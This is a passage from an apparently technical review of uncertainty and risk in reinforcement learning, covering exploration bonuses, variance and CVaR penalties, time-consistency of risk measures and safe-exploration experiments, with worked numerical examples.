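| Bayesian Q-learning (1998) | 0.74 | 2,178 | 2,212 |

Rewards varied between versions with standard deviations of over 400, so the differences in reward are not very informative. Antonov and Dayan suspect that the task was too easy to separate the two categorical agents. The task may also have hidden the overestimate, because both loops ended in random rewards, which inflated the bonus for both. A choice between a loop with random rewards and one with a fixed reward would have been a harder test. The Bayesian agent did produce better estimates. When all the agents learned from the same stream of experience, its distribution was the most stable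 and captured both peaks, while the ordinary agents' estimates swung with each new reward.

### Trusting rewards less while they are uncertain

*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) also describes a tabular Bayesian agent. It learns a model of the environment, with Dirichlet beliefs about which state follows each action and separate beliefs about the rewards. Its exploration rule does not use return distributions, but it addresses a problem that affects every additive bonus. When an agent knows little about an action, its reward estimate is also unreliable, and adding a bonus does not reduce the error in that estimate.

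EUBRL blends the two quantities instead. If r is the estimated reward, E the epistemic uncertainty and P = E/E_max the uncertainty as a share of its maximum, the agent plans with the reward

(1 − P) · r + P · E

At first P is close to 1 and the agent almost ignores its reward estimates. As evidence accumulates, P falls and the agent relies on the estimates more. If E_max is 2, E is 1 and the estimated reward is 0.8, the blended reward is 0.9. If that estimate is too high by 0.4, the blended reward is too high by only 0.2. With an additive bonus, the result would be too high by the full 0.4.

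Ma and Lee proved that, for a broad class of priors, the agent's total regret over a long run is within logarithmic factors of the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee. Their experiments used small but difficult tasks. These are the average total rewards over 1,000 steps and 500 seeds:

| Method | Chain (random) | Loop (deterministic) |
|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| BEB, a bonus based on visit counts | 3,430 | 386 |
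| RMAX, maximum reward for anything unknown | 3,090 | 394 |
| PSRL, Thompson sampling over models | 3,158 | 377 |
| The same kind of planning without a bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

EUBRL's margins over the best rival methods are small. On Chain, a method with a variance-based bonus reached 3,465, which is within the margin of error of EUBRL's score. The gap widened on larger tasks. A version of EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved every size of deep sea grid tested in all 20 runs, even with random transitions and a decoy whose random payoff had a mean of zero. Thompson sampling scaled poorly even on the deterministic grid, and Ma and Lee attribute this to drawing new models too often.

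Their analysis also identifies ways the agent can fail. If the prior is confidently wrong, E starts out low and the agent can stay with the worse of two arms indefinitely. The agent can also fail if it estimates epistemic uncertainty from the observed variance of the rewards, as one common prior does. In a deterministic environment that variance can be zero, so the estimate can vanish too early. A lever that gave a reward of 100 on one pull in fifty would cause a similar problem. After a few pulls with no reward, it would look both riskless and well understood. Small prior parameters reduce the problem, and in practice Ma and Lee found that this prior adapted well.

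### Deep epistemic value functions

EUBRL solves its whole model again whenever it updates its policy, which is impractical for large environments. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) returned to neural networks and to the prior functions of Osband and colleagues. They found three reasons why such agents work well in some environments and badly in others, and built an agent, DEVOTE, to address them.

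One weakness is the prior function. In a regression test, an ordinary ensemble and an ensemble with standard random networks as priors both gave confident predictions in the gaps between clusters of data. DEVOTE builds its priors from random cosine waves instead. The designer sets how quickly the waves vary, which controls how far from the data the agent's predictions stay confident.

A further weakness arises in the Bellman target. In the original design, each prediction includes a fixed random function g, so the target contains γg(s′, a′) while the current prediction contains g(s, a). The trainable network has to learn the difference between these arbitrary numbers as if it were part of the reward. DEVOTE gives the work to separate networks:

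- A base network b learns the ordinary average return from the rewards.
- A corrector c learns to output −g for the states and actions the agent has visited, so the novelty |c + g| falls towards zero there and usually stays larger elsewhere.
- A third network n learns how much novelty lies ahead, with the target γ(|c + g| + n), evaluated at the next state and action.

This handles the action "walk", which leads to a lever the agent has never pulled. After 400 walks, the novelty of "walk" itself is close to 0. If the lever's novelty is 1 and γ is 0.9, n for "walk" is about 0.9, so the agent still has a reason to go to the lever.

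The remaining weakness is that the goal of exploration keeps changing, because each discovery removes the novelty that attracted the agent. A network trained on many such changing targets can lose its ability to learn new ones, so every 250,000 steps DEVOTE moves the weights of n and of the exploring policy halfway towards new random values. Without these resets, a growing share of the policy's neurons became inactive in a U-shaped maze, and the agent stopped reaching new places.

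DEVOTE controls simulated robots with continuous movements, so it uses separate policy networks instead of comparing a list of Q-values. One policy maximises b and the other maximises b + β(n + |c + g|), averaged over eight priors, with b rescaled to a comparable size. The second policy collects all the data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues kept β at 1 in every environment and ran five seeds per task. In three tasks without rewards, they measured how much of the environment each agent covered. DEVOTE beat all four rivals in a spiral maze and with a running robot, and it matched the best of them on a 50 × 50 deep sea grid. Thompson sampling with prior functions did well in the maze but gained little in the other two tasks. DEVOTE also earned the highest returns in two tasks with rewards, one with a four-legged robot in a maze and one with a robot that moves objects. The researchers offer no theoretical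 guarantees and have not tested the method on images.

The corrector has an exact, unchanging target for every state and action, so random rewards cannot inflate the novelty signal. The left lever would not distract DEVOTE the way it distracts an agent with a variance bonus. But the signal does not reflect how many tries it takes to estimate a noisy action's average payoff. The corrector could learn its target for the left lever within 16 pulls, when the standard error of the average payoff is still 1.25 points. It would learn its target just as quickly for a lever that always pays the same, although one pull is enough to find that lever's payoff.

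## Penalising bad outcomes in stochastic environments

A designer who wants an agent to avoid a harm can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the harm occurs, and the agent still maximises its mean return. Alternatively, the designer can leave the rewards unchanged and add a risk penalty to the rule that ranks actions by their return distributions. The agent may then choose an action with a lower mean return because its bad outcomes are milder or rarer.

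Suppose the left lever damages a robot's arm whenever it gives a reward of 0. A designer who subtracts 3 points for the damage changes the lever's two equally likely rewards from 10 and 0 to 10 and −3, which lowers the mean from 5 to 3.5. A designer who instead subtracts half a standard deviation from every action's score lowers the lever's score from 5 to 2.5, without knowing anything about the arm. In both cases the agent prefers another lever that always gives 4. The damage penalty works with an ordinary DQN, but the standard deviation penalty needs an estimate of how much the return varies, such as the aleatoric variance that UA-DQN gets from its two auxiliary networks.

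### Variance, tails and good surprises

A variance penalty typically has the form that UA-DQN uses, with λ for the strength of the penalty:

score = mean − λ · standard deviation

Some agents subtract the variance itself, but then the right λ depends on the scale of the rewards.

This score penalises returns above the mean as much as returns equally far below it. Suppose one action always returns 5, and another returns 5 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1. The variable action has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, so with λ = 0.5 it scores 4.5. The agent therefore chooses the action that always returns 5, although the other never returns less than that.

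Three other measures concentrate on the bad outcomes:

- Lower-tail variance is the average squared shortfall below the mean, where returns above the mean count as zero.
- Value at risk, or VaR, at level τ is the τ-quantile of the return.
- CVaR at level τ is the average return over the worst fraction τ of outcomes.

In the example, the lower-tail variance of the variable action is 0.9. Its square root is 0.95, so with λ = 0.5 the action scores 5.53 and wins. The 10% VaR and the 10% CVaR are 5 for both actions, which is a tie. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, avoid such ties with a weighted average:

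score = α · mean + (1 − α) · VaR or CVaR

With α = 0.5, the variable action scores 5.5 and the constant one 5.

VaR is easy to read off a set of learned quantiles, but it doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are. If an action returns −10 with probability 4% and 5 otherwise, its 5% VaR is 5. Changing the −10 to −1,000 would leave the VaR at 5 but lower the 5% CVaR from −7 to −799.

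### The cliff experiment

Clements and colleagues tested a variance penalty on a 2 × 5 grid inspired by the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small environments for studying safe behaviour. The agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. It loses 1 point per time step and gains 10 at the goal. When it is on the ledge, wind has a 5% chance of knocking it off, and a fall restarts the environment. The route along the ledge returns 4.8 points on average, while a longer route away from the edge always returns 4.

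They trained four agents with 30 random seeds each and counted the falls during training. From most falls to fewest, the order was:

| Agent | Risk penalty | Why it fell |
|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | None | It took the ledge and also made ε-greedy random moves |
| UA-DQN, λ = 0 | None | It took the ledge |
| UA-DQN, λ = 0.5 | Based on the variance of the learned quantiles | It was slow to find the safe route |
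| UA-DQN, λ = 0.5 | Based on the covariance between two networks | It found the safe route sooner |

All four agents learned the task quickly and differed only in how they chose actions. Both agents with a penalty ended up on the safe route, so the gap between them comes from falls before they settled on it.

Some arithmetic shows how large λ had to be. Clements and colleagues do not give the number of windy tiles. Assume that there are three, that a fall ends the episode and that there is no discounting. The ledge route then takes four steps:

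| Outcome on the ledge | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0.857 | 6 |
| Falls from the first windy tile | 0.050 | −1 |
| Falls from the second | 0.048 | −2 |
| Falls from the third | 0.045 | −3 |

The ledge's mean return is about 4.86, close to the reported 4.8, and its standard deviation is about 2.8. Its score is 4.86 − 2.8λ, so the safe route scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.31. At λ = 0.5 the ledge scores 3.46. At λ = 0.25 it would have scored 4.16, and the same agents would have chosen it. An agent that ranked the routes by CVaR would choose the safe one at any level below about 57%. At the 10% level, for example, the ledge's CVaR is −2.4, the average of its worst 10% of outcomes.

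The biased estimator may have led to more falls because it counts a single network's errors as chance, and these errors are larger on routes the agent has seldom taken. With the same numbers, suppose the agent has both means right, but its quantiles for the safe route still have a standard deviation of 2. The safe route then scores 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3, which is less than the ledge's 3.46. The agent keeps returning to the ledge, and sometimes falls, until the false spread drops below about 1.1. This fits Clements and colleagues' explanation that overestimating the aleatoric uncertainty delayed the discovery of the safe route. The two-network estimate is less inflated, so the safe route looks safe earlier.

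### What the designer has to know

A risk-neutral agent would make the same choice if the penalty for falling were large enough. The ledge is better by 0.86 points on average, and the agent falls on 14.3% of its attempts, so the penalty per fall has to exceed 0.86/0.143, or about 6 points.

To set such a penalty, the designer must foresee the harm, detect it when it happens and decide how many points to deduct for it. The designer can set λ without doing any of this. But λ penalises variation in general, so the agent will also give up expected return to avoid harmless variation.

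Neither number refers to the wind, so both kinds of agent can adapt when the wind changes, once they have relearned the returns. These are the values at which the safe route starts to win, under the same assumptions as before:

| Wind | Mean on the ledge | Standard deviation | λ needed | Cost per fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.76 | 1.36 | 1.29 | 59 |
| 5% | 4.86 | 2.80 | 0.31 | 6 |
| 8% | 4.24 | 3.32 | 0.07 | 1 |
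| 10% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 0 | 0 |

With either method, an agent that avoids the ledge when the wind is 5% still avoids it at 8%. At 10%, even an agent without a penalty takes the safe route. If the wind weakens to 1%, agents with λ = 0.5 or a 7-point penalty for falling go back to the ledge. That is the right decision if a fall is only as bad as losing 7 points, but not if the designer chose 7 just because it kept the agent off the ledge in stronger wind.

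A variance penalty and a fixed penalty per fall behave differently when falls become common. At 50% wind the agent falls on seven of eight attempts, but the standard deviation of the return is only 2.6, lower than at 5% wind, because falling is now the predictable outcome. Subtracting 6 points per fall lowers the mean by 0.86 points at 5% wind and by 5.25 at 50%. In this grid the low mean would keep the agent away from the ledge anyway. But where a harm barely affects the mean, a variance penalty can shrink just as the harm becomes nearly certain.

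It is difficult in practice to decide how heavily to penalise harms. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Knox and others of published reward functions for autonomous driving. Even under the most risk-averse of these functions, a policy could count as acceptable while crashing 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated that drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers do.

Some attitudes to risk cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current transition. Suppose the designer cares about the square root of the total score, so that each additional point matters less than the last. An agent with no points should take a sure 4 points over a coin flip for 12 or nothing, because √4 = 2 and half of √12 is 1.73. An agent that already has 100 points should take the coin flip, because the average square root is 10.29 with the flip and 10.20 with the sure 4 points. The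 two agents face the same choice in the same state, so such a reward cannot produce both decisions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that this kind of reward cannot express any of the standard risk-averse utility functions (exponential, quadratic and isoelastic, which includes the square root).

### The best CVaR at every step

In each state, a distributional agent such as IQN can calculate the CVaR of each action's return and take the action with the highest CVaR. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* that this procedure does not necessarily optimise the CVaR of the whole return. They illustrate the failure with a two-step task. At each step, the agent either accepts a sure loss of 5 points or takes a gamble that wins 100 points with 90% probability and loses 10 otherwise.

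An agent that uses the 10% CVaR reasons backwards from the second step. The worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes are all losses of 10, so the agent prefers the sure loss of 5. At the first step it takes that later choice as given. Gambling first would then lead to −15 in the worst tenth of cases, while the sure loss leads to −10. So the agent loses 5 points twice:

| Plan | Possible returns | 10% CVaR |
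|---|---|---|
| Sure loss twice | −10 | −10 |
| Gamble, then sure loss | 95 (90%) or −15 (10%) | −15 |
| Gamble twice | 200 (81%), 90 (18%) or −20 (1%) | 79 |

Gambling twice is better by 89 points on the agent's own criterion. (The paper's table lists 7.9 for this plan, which omits the division by 0.1.) The agent loses both gambles only once in a hundred attempts, so the worst tenth of outcomes for the whole plan consists mostly of cases where it won one. For the second step alone, the worst tenth of outcomes are all losses.

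CVaR is therefore time-inconsistent. The plan that looks best at the start includes a choice that the agent will reject when it gets there. The issue also matters for models of people and animals. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, used CVaR to reanalyse human choices in a standard two-step task and found substantial risk aversion, which earlier analyses had treated as a tendency to repeat choices. They then explored time-consistent variants of CVaR.

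One way to get consistency is to replace static CVaR, which is the CVaR of the whole return, with a nested risk measure. A nested measure applies CVaR at every step to the next reward plus the value of what follows, which is itself a CVaR. *Distributional Method for Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Jaimungal and Martin, 2023) uses nested measures because they have a Bellman equation, and a policy that depends only on the current state is then optimal even among policies that use the full history. In the paper's setting, the agent may do better by choosing its actions at random, so the method has to evaluate mixtures of actions as well as single ones.

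However, nested CVaR becomes more pessimistic as the number of steps grows, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains. At a level of 50%, it is calculated as if the worse half of the possible transitions occurred at every step. For example, suppose ten coin flips each pay 1 point for heads. The nested 50% CVaR is 0, although the probability of scoring 0 is only 1 in 1,024. The static 50% CVaR is about 3.8, and the mean is 5.

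Distributional agents usually choose the action with the best CVaR at each step, but this does not reliably solve the nested problem either. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that such agents learn policies optimal for neither objective.

### Tracking the reward so far

Optimising static CVaR requires the agent to remember how it has done. In 2011 Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed that a single extra number is enough. Their method starts from a formula for CVaR in terms of a target return b:

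CVaR = the highest value, over all b, of b − (average shortfall below b) / τ

For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise an average, which dynamic programming can do. But it has to know how far it still is from the target. Ávila Pires and colleagues call this number the stock. It starts at −b, and after each reward r the agent updates it by

stock ← (stock + r) / γ

The division by γ keeps the stock on the same scale as the discounted rewards still to come.

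With γ = 1, τ = 0.1 and a target of 90, the stock in the two-gamble example starts at −90. If the agent loses the first gamble, the stock falls to −100. Accepting the sure loss would then leave it 105 points short. Gambling again leaves it 110 points short with a probability of 10% and exactly on target otherwise, an average shortfall of 11, so it gambles. If the agent wins the first gamble, its stock rises to +10 and it will reach the target whatever it does next. The average shortfall of the whole plan is therefore 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, and the formula gives 90 − 1.1/0.1 = 79. A search over other targets finds no higher value.

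Ávila Pires and colleagues extended the approach to dynamic programming over whole return distributions. They note that without the stock, such methods can optimise only the mean and exponential utilities, not CVaR or variance penalties. Adding the stock lets these methods optimise a much broader class of objectives, including static CVaR through the target formula. Given enough computation and a fine enough search over starting stocks, they provably find a policy whose CVaR is as close to the best as desired.

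A QR-DQN-style agent was tested on CVaR in a 4 × 4 grid with two exits. One was safe. The other was better on average, but the cells around it took away 2 points half of the time. The agent was trained 30 times, and each trained agent was then run for 200 episodes at several levels of τ, with only the starting stock changed. At low τ the agent went to the safe exit, and as τ rose it went to the risky one more often. A designer could therefore adjust the agent's attitude to risk after a single training run.

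The agent also sometimes failed to reach either exit and got a return of zero, which is poor at every level of τ. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace this to estimation errors. If the agent wrongly predicts that no action will lead to a shortfall, all actions tie and it moves at random. Meanwhile, the division by γ makes a negative stock more negative at every step, until no future reward can make up for it.

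Another difficulty is that Bäuerle and Ott's method gives the agent no feedback until the end, when its final shortfall is known. Muni and colleagues spread the feedback over time by making each step's reward the reduction in the shortfall. With the target of 90, losing the first gamble raises the shortfall from 90 to 100, for a reward of −10. Winning the second then removes the shortfall, for a reward of 100. The rewards total 90, which is the starting shortfall minus the final one. Every plan starts with the same shortfall, so the change doesn't affect how plans are ranked.

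This change also fixes a convergence problem. The original update converges to the right answer only from specially shaped starting estimates. If the estimates are bounded, as they usually are in practice, it converges to zero everywhere, which gives no basis for choosing actions. The new update is a contraction for any bounded estimates. Muni and colleagues divide the possible stocks into a grid, prove bounds on the resulting error, and obtain policies for all risk levels from one run.

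A general recipe from Ávila Pires and colleagues gives the same reward for this objective. Adding the stock to the state therefore lets a reward express some risk preferences that no reward can express in the original states. This makes the distinction between a penalty in the reward and a penalty on risk less sharp than it first appears.

Several researchers had tried to avoid the stock by splitting static CVaR into a separate CVaR problem for each next state, each with its own risk level. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that this method can fail. It constructs a decision process in which the method needs contradictory choices at different starting risk levels, so no single solution works for all of them.

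### The price of caution in other tests

Théate and Ernst compared DQN with a risk-sensitive distributional agent on three 3 × 3 grids. The risk-sensitive agent gave equal weight to the mean and the 10% VaR. In "risky rewards", one exit gives a reward of 0.3 on average with little noise, and another at the same distance gives about 1 with 75% probability and about −1 otherwise. In "risky transitions", the short route runs against a random wind. "Risky grid world" combines random rewards with random transitions, and its shortest path leads past a trap.

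| Grid | Mean: DQN | Mean: risk-sensitive | 10% VaR: DQN | 10% VaR: risk-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky rewards | 0.300 | 0.100 | −1.246 | −0.126 |
| Risky transitions | 0.703 | 0.625 | 0.118 | 0.346 |
| Risky grid world | 0.347 | 0.333 | −1.030 | 0.018 |

The same risk preference reduced mean return by very different amounts in the two environments. In the risky grid world, the agent lost 0.014 points of mean return and improved its 10% VaR by more than a point. In risky rewards, a similar improvement reduced the mean by 0.2 points, or two thirds. The two agents being compared used different learning algorithms, but Théate and Ernst report that they performed very similarly with the risk weight switched off, so the penalty probably explains the differences. The grids were built to have one cautious and one risky solution, so the results provide little evidence about tasks in which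 the risks are harder to locate.

The agent of Théate and Ernst and UA-DQN make different assumptions about later choices. UA-DQN learns from QR-DQN's targets, which assume that the agent will take the action with the highest mean return from the next state on. It therefore penalises the returns of a policy that takes more risks than its own. Suppose a corridor leads to a room with a safe exit and a risky exit that is slightly better on average. UA-DQN penalises the corridor for the risky exit, although it would take the safe one when it got there. The agent of Théate and Ernst uses its risk-sensitive score in the targets as well as to choose actions, so its predictions match its behaviour. The objection of Zhou and colleagues still applies to it, because it scores the remaining return afresh in every state.

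### Pessimism about overestimated values

Some agents subtract a measure of uncertainty to correct overestimated values rather than to avoid harm. The Bellman target uses the action with the highest estimated value, which is often an action the network has overestimated. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.5 on average. The error then passes into the value estimates for earlier states. Many agents compensate by lowering the target, a correction known as pessimism.

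Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, bases this correction on aleatoric uncertainty. The agent, STAC, has one network that chooses actions, the actor, and one that estimates their values, the critic. The critic outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each action. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, its target is

r + γ · (μ(s′, a′) − βσ(s′, a′))

Here σ covers only the variation that arises in a single step from random rewards, random transitions and the changing policy. The actor also maximises μ − βσ.

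β and λ have different purposes, although the formula looks like a risk penalty. Pessimism is meant to cancel an error, so the ideal β lowers the estimate to the true mean, whereas a risk penalty is meant to lower the score below the mean even when the estimate is perfect. Özalp's measurements reflect this. Too little pessimism made the critic overestimate returns and hurt performance in several tasks, while too much made it underestimate them and hurt performance in others.

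| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.375 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a simulated robot that hops | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
| LunarLander, with wind and turbulence | 265.7 | 263.8 | 157.2 | 14.3 | −77.7 |

In this sweep, with five seeds per task, three of the nine tasks had their best results with no pessimism. Hopper's dynamics are deterministic, so the variation there comes from learning. In LunarLander, much of the variation comes from the simulated weather, and correcting for it as if it were an error apparently ruined the agent's performance.

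Subtracting βσ in the target also repeats the penalty at every later step, as a nested risk measure does. In a long episode with γ = 0.99, if each step adds independent variation with the same σ, these penalties add up to about 99βσ, while the standard deviation of the whole return is about 7σ. Setting β = 0.5 then has roughly the same effect as setting λ = 7 in a penalty on the whole return.

Risk aversion appears as a by-product. In one test, STAC had to move a point to a target past a circular danger zone, where each step carried up to a 10% chance of a penalty of 10. It took a wider detour when β was higher. Özalp ran a single seed for each value of β and presents the test as an illustration.

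Most earlier agents base their pessimism on epistemic uncertainty, for example by using the lower of two critics' estimates. Özalp objects that this steers the agent away from the unfamiliar actions it should explore. STAC scored higher than a variant with two such critics in eight of nine tasks. But Özalp picked the best β and dropout setting for each task, and in LunarLander the best β was 0, so STAC's advantage there cannot have come from its pessimism.

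### Harms that a penalty misses

A risk penalty acts on returns, so it can only discourage harms that change the reward. In the cliff grid, a fall lowers the return because the agent forfeits the 10 points at the goal. If the designer lowers that reward to 2, crossing the ledge returns −2, and a fall returns −1, −2 or −3. The mean on the ledge is then −2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.31, and the safe route returns −4. The agent is as likely to fall as before, but λ would have to exceed 6.5 to keep it off the ledge. Judging routes by their lower tail would not help either, since even the worst fall returns more than the safe route. An explicit penalty of about 14 points for each fall would still work. If the agent breaks something on its way and the reward does not register it, the episode counts as perfectly safe under every measure in this section.

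Even when a harm affects the reward, a risk measure can penalise it only if it appears in the learned return distribution. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each episode, an agent has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without seeing it. Until the agent sees the disaster, the estimated variance and CVaR don't reflect it, and a penalty for it in the reward has no effect either.

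Even after the agent has seen the disaster, its estimated return distribution may not represent it accurately. With a lower limit of −10, for example, C51 treats a loss of 1,000 as a loss of 10. QR-DQN with 200 quantiles has its lowest quantile at the 0.25% level, so with the plain quantile loss, an outcome with a probability of 0.1% does not move even that quantile, however bad the outcome is. A loss of 5,000 points at that probability lowers the true mean by 5, but QR-DQN's estimate of the mean leaves out this drop because it is calculated from the same quantiles. An ordinary DQN averages its targets directly, so its Q-value would reflect the loss.

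## Using one uncertainty estimate for both exploration and risk

An agent may need to explore and to be careful at the same time, for example while it is still learning a task in which some actions cause random damage. Many distributional agents have only one measure of spread to guide them in both. The argument against using it for both has three premises:

1. To explore well, an agent should raise the scores of actions it knows little about.
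2. To avoid risk, it should lower the scores of actions that can turn out badly by chance.
3. A single measure of spread can be equally large for a poorly known action and for a risky one.

If all three are true, no single weight on that measure can serve both aims. Suppose the agent adds a bonus of c times the spread U to an action's mean return and subtracts a penalty of λ times the same spread. The score is then

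mean + cU − λU = mean + (c − λ)U

The designer chooses a bonus and a penalty, but only the difference between them affects what the agent does. A bonus of 1.5 with a penalty of 1 gives the same behaviour as a bonus of 0.5 with no penalty.

For example, an agent might have three actions. The first is a gamble that the agent knows well, with a mean return of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. The second has no randomness, but the agent has never tried it. The agent's best guess for the second action's return is 4, and its belief about that return has a standard deviation of 3. The third action always returns 4.5.

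| Action | Mean | Spread | One estimate, weight 1 | One estimate, weight −0.5 | Separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar gamble | 5 | 3, from chance | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Unfamiliar calm action | 4 | 3, from lack of knowledge | 7 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Sure return | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With one estimate, the gamble scores 1 point higher than the unfamiliar action at any weight, so the agent never tries the unfamiliar action. It gambles if the weight is above −1/6 and takes the sure return if the weight is lower. The last column weights the two kinds of uncertainty separately, with a bonus weight of 1 for lack of knowledge and a penalty weight of 0.5 for chance. With these weights, the agent tries the unfamiliar action first and ranks the gamble last.

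A more elaborate formula would not help, because any score that depends only on the mean and the spread, and rises with the mean, ranks the gamble above the unfamiliar action. Using the tails instead of the spread also fails if the agent pools chance and lack of knowledge into one distribution. The two levers from the introduction have the same pooled forecast, 0 or 10 with even odds, so their quantiles, CVaR and tails are also the same. Drawing a random value from each forecast would make the agent sometimes try the unfamiliar action, but it would also keep the agent gambling forever.

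One estimate is enough when one kind of uncertainty is absent. A deterministic environment has no randomness to avoid, and a fully trained agent in familiar surroundings has little left to learn. The argument against using one estimate for both applies to agents still learning in a stochastic environment. Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022), in *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, make the same criticism of agents that explore by rewarding variance, arguing that the two uncertainties stay entangled during training and that the designer cannot control them independently.

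### Changing the weight over time

An agent could use one estimate for exploration first and for caution later. The decaying bonus of Mavrin and colleagues shrinks the weight on the spread to zero but never makes it negative. *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and Yun, 2022) lets the weight change sign. Its agents score an action by averaging its quantiles over a range of levels. The range starts at 0.75 to 1, so only the best quarter of outcomes counts. Its lower end then slides down to 0, which makes the agent risk-neutral. In some runs the upper end also slides down, to 0.25, and the agent finishes risk-averse.

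They tested this on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which several agents each control one unit in a battle and see only part of the map. A schedule that ended at neutral had a higher final win rate than a fixed neutral attitude in six of eight scenarios. A schedule that ended at risk-averse beat a fixed risk-averse attitude in seven, and neither version won any battles in the eighth. The largest gains came in the MMM2 scenario, where the win rate rose from 4% to 52% with a neutral finish and from 0.2% to 61% with a risk-averse one. Agents that stayed risk-seeking failed in every scenario.

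The schedules had these large effects even though they lasted only 10,000 to 50,000 of the 8 million training steps, or at most 0.6%. Oh and colleagues found that longer schedules did worse. So early in training, a learned distribution consists mostly of untrained outputs, so the optimism may have helped by making behaviour more varied at that stage, regardless of what the spread measured. The experiments don't show whether the final agents avoided risk, because the win rate measures average success.

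In the three-action example, a schedule from 1 to −0.5 would fail because the agent would never try the unfamiliar action. It would gamble until the weight fell below −1/6 and then switch to the sure return. It would need another source of exploration, such as the ε-greedy random moves that the StarCraft agents also made throughout.

*Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also schedules the risk level to move from risk-seeking to risk-neutral. Its convergence argument holds for any fixed risk level if the ordinary distributional update with a greedy policy is a contraction. Bellemare and colleagues showed with a counterexample that this condition can fail while the policy is still changing.

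### Pessimism that helps exploration

The premise that exploration calls for optimism also has apparent counterexamples. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, report that moderately pessimistic agents explored better than risk-neutral ones. Their method is a policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of computing a score for each. After each batch of N episodes, it ranks them from worst to best by total reward and gives the i-th episode a weight proportional to

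w′(i/N) + w′((i − 1)/N)

where w′ is the slope of a function w that the designer chooses. If w is a straight line, all episodes count equally. With w(p) = 2p − p², four episodes get weights in the ratio 7 : 5 : 3 : 1, so the agent learns mostly from its failures.

In six Safety Gym environments, where simulated robots move among randomly placed obstacles, pessimistic weights reduced the penalties from accidents and increased total reward. When the researchers limited these penalties, pessimistic agents collected more positive reward at the permitted level than risk-neutral agents.

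The agent is pessimistic about past episodes. It does not lower an action's score for being unfamiliar, and it has no estimate of its epistemic uncertainty. One plausible reason it explores better is that giving little weight to successes makes it slower to settle on the first behaviour that works. The result shows that risk aversion and better exploration can occur together, but not that one measure of spread can produce both.

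### Using one spread only for caution

Malekzadeh and colleagues argue for a composite estimate. Their agent, UUaE, describes the return as a mixture of five Gaussians whose parameters are themselves uncertain. It represents its belief about them by ten weighted points and summarises that belief by its first ten moments, which are averages of the parameters' powers. A network trained on Bellman targets then outputs one return distribution that takes the belief into account. The agent chooses the action with the highest

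mean − variance

Over ten random seeds, UUaE collected more reward than three other agents on two Atari games with rare rewards and on a highway driving simulator. The first agent acted on epistemic uncertainty alone and did much worse on the driving simulator. The second was DLTV, by Mavrin and colleagues, and the third added epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together.

The published UUaE algorithm has no exploration bonus, takes no random actions and does not sample from the belief, so it is unclear what makes it explore. If the variance includes uncertainty about the parameters, subtracting it should steer the agent away from unfamiliar actions. In the three-action example, the scores would be −4 for the gamble, −5 for the unfamiliar action and 4.5 for the sure return, so the agent would never learn what the unfamiliar action does. As with any penalty on the variance itself, the choice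 also depends on the scale of the rewards.

Some exploration can come from the network. Its estimates shift during training, and an untrained output may have a small variance by accident, which makes an unknown action look safe. UUaE also has an advantage over agents such as DLTV because it is not drawn to noisy actions. Its results are therefore good evidence against favoring actions with noisy returns, but weaker evidence for a composite estimate, because none of the agents it was compared with combined a bonus for epistemic uncertainty with a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty.

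Théate and Ernst also use one risk-sensitive score for both exploration and decisions, arguing that an agent may need to manage risk while it learns. Their score includes no bonus for actions the agent has not tried.

A single spread estimate is easier to defend in the drone experiment from *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, where Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023) trained a palm-sized quadcopter to fly around obstacles using four laser sensors. During flight, its IQN agent measures the variance of the lower half of the return distribution around the median and uses this variance to set the CVaR level. When the variance rises, the level falls and the drone becomes more careful.

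The rule adjusts two weights by the change in lower-tail variance at each step. The changes add up, so the level depends only on how the current variance compares with its value at the start. If the weights begin equal, the paper's settings give

CVaR level = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^d)

where d is the increase in lower-tail variance since the start. The level is 0.55 when d is 0, 0.34 when d is 1 and 0.21 when d is 2. In simulation and in real flights, the adaptive drone achieved a better balance of speed and safety than versions with a fixed neutral or risk-averse attitude.

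Here the spread is used only to adjust caution after training. During training, Liu and colleagues drew a random CVaR level for each episode so that the drone would gather varied experience. They treat the lower-tail variance as a measure of randomness and limited sensing, which is reasonable in surroundings like those used in training. In unfamiliar surroundings, the lower tail would also reflect untrained outputs, whose spread could as easily be too narrow as too wide.

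### When an unfamiliar action may be dangerous

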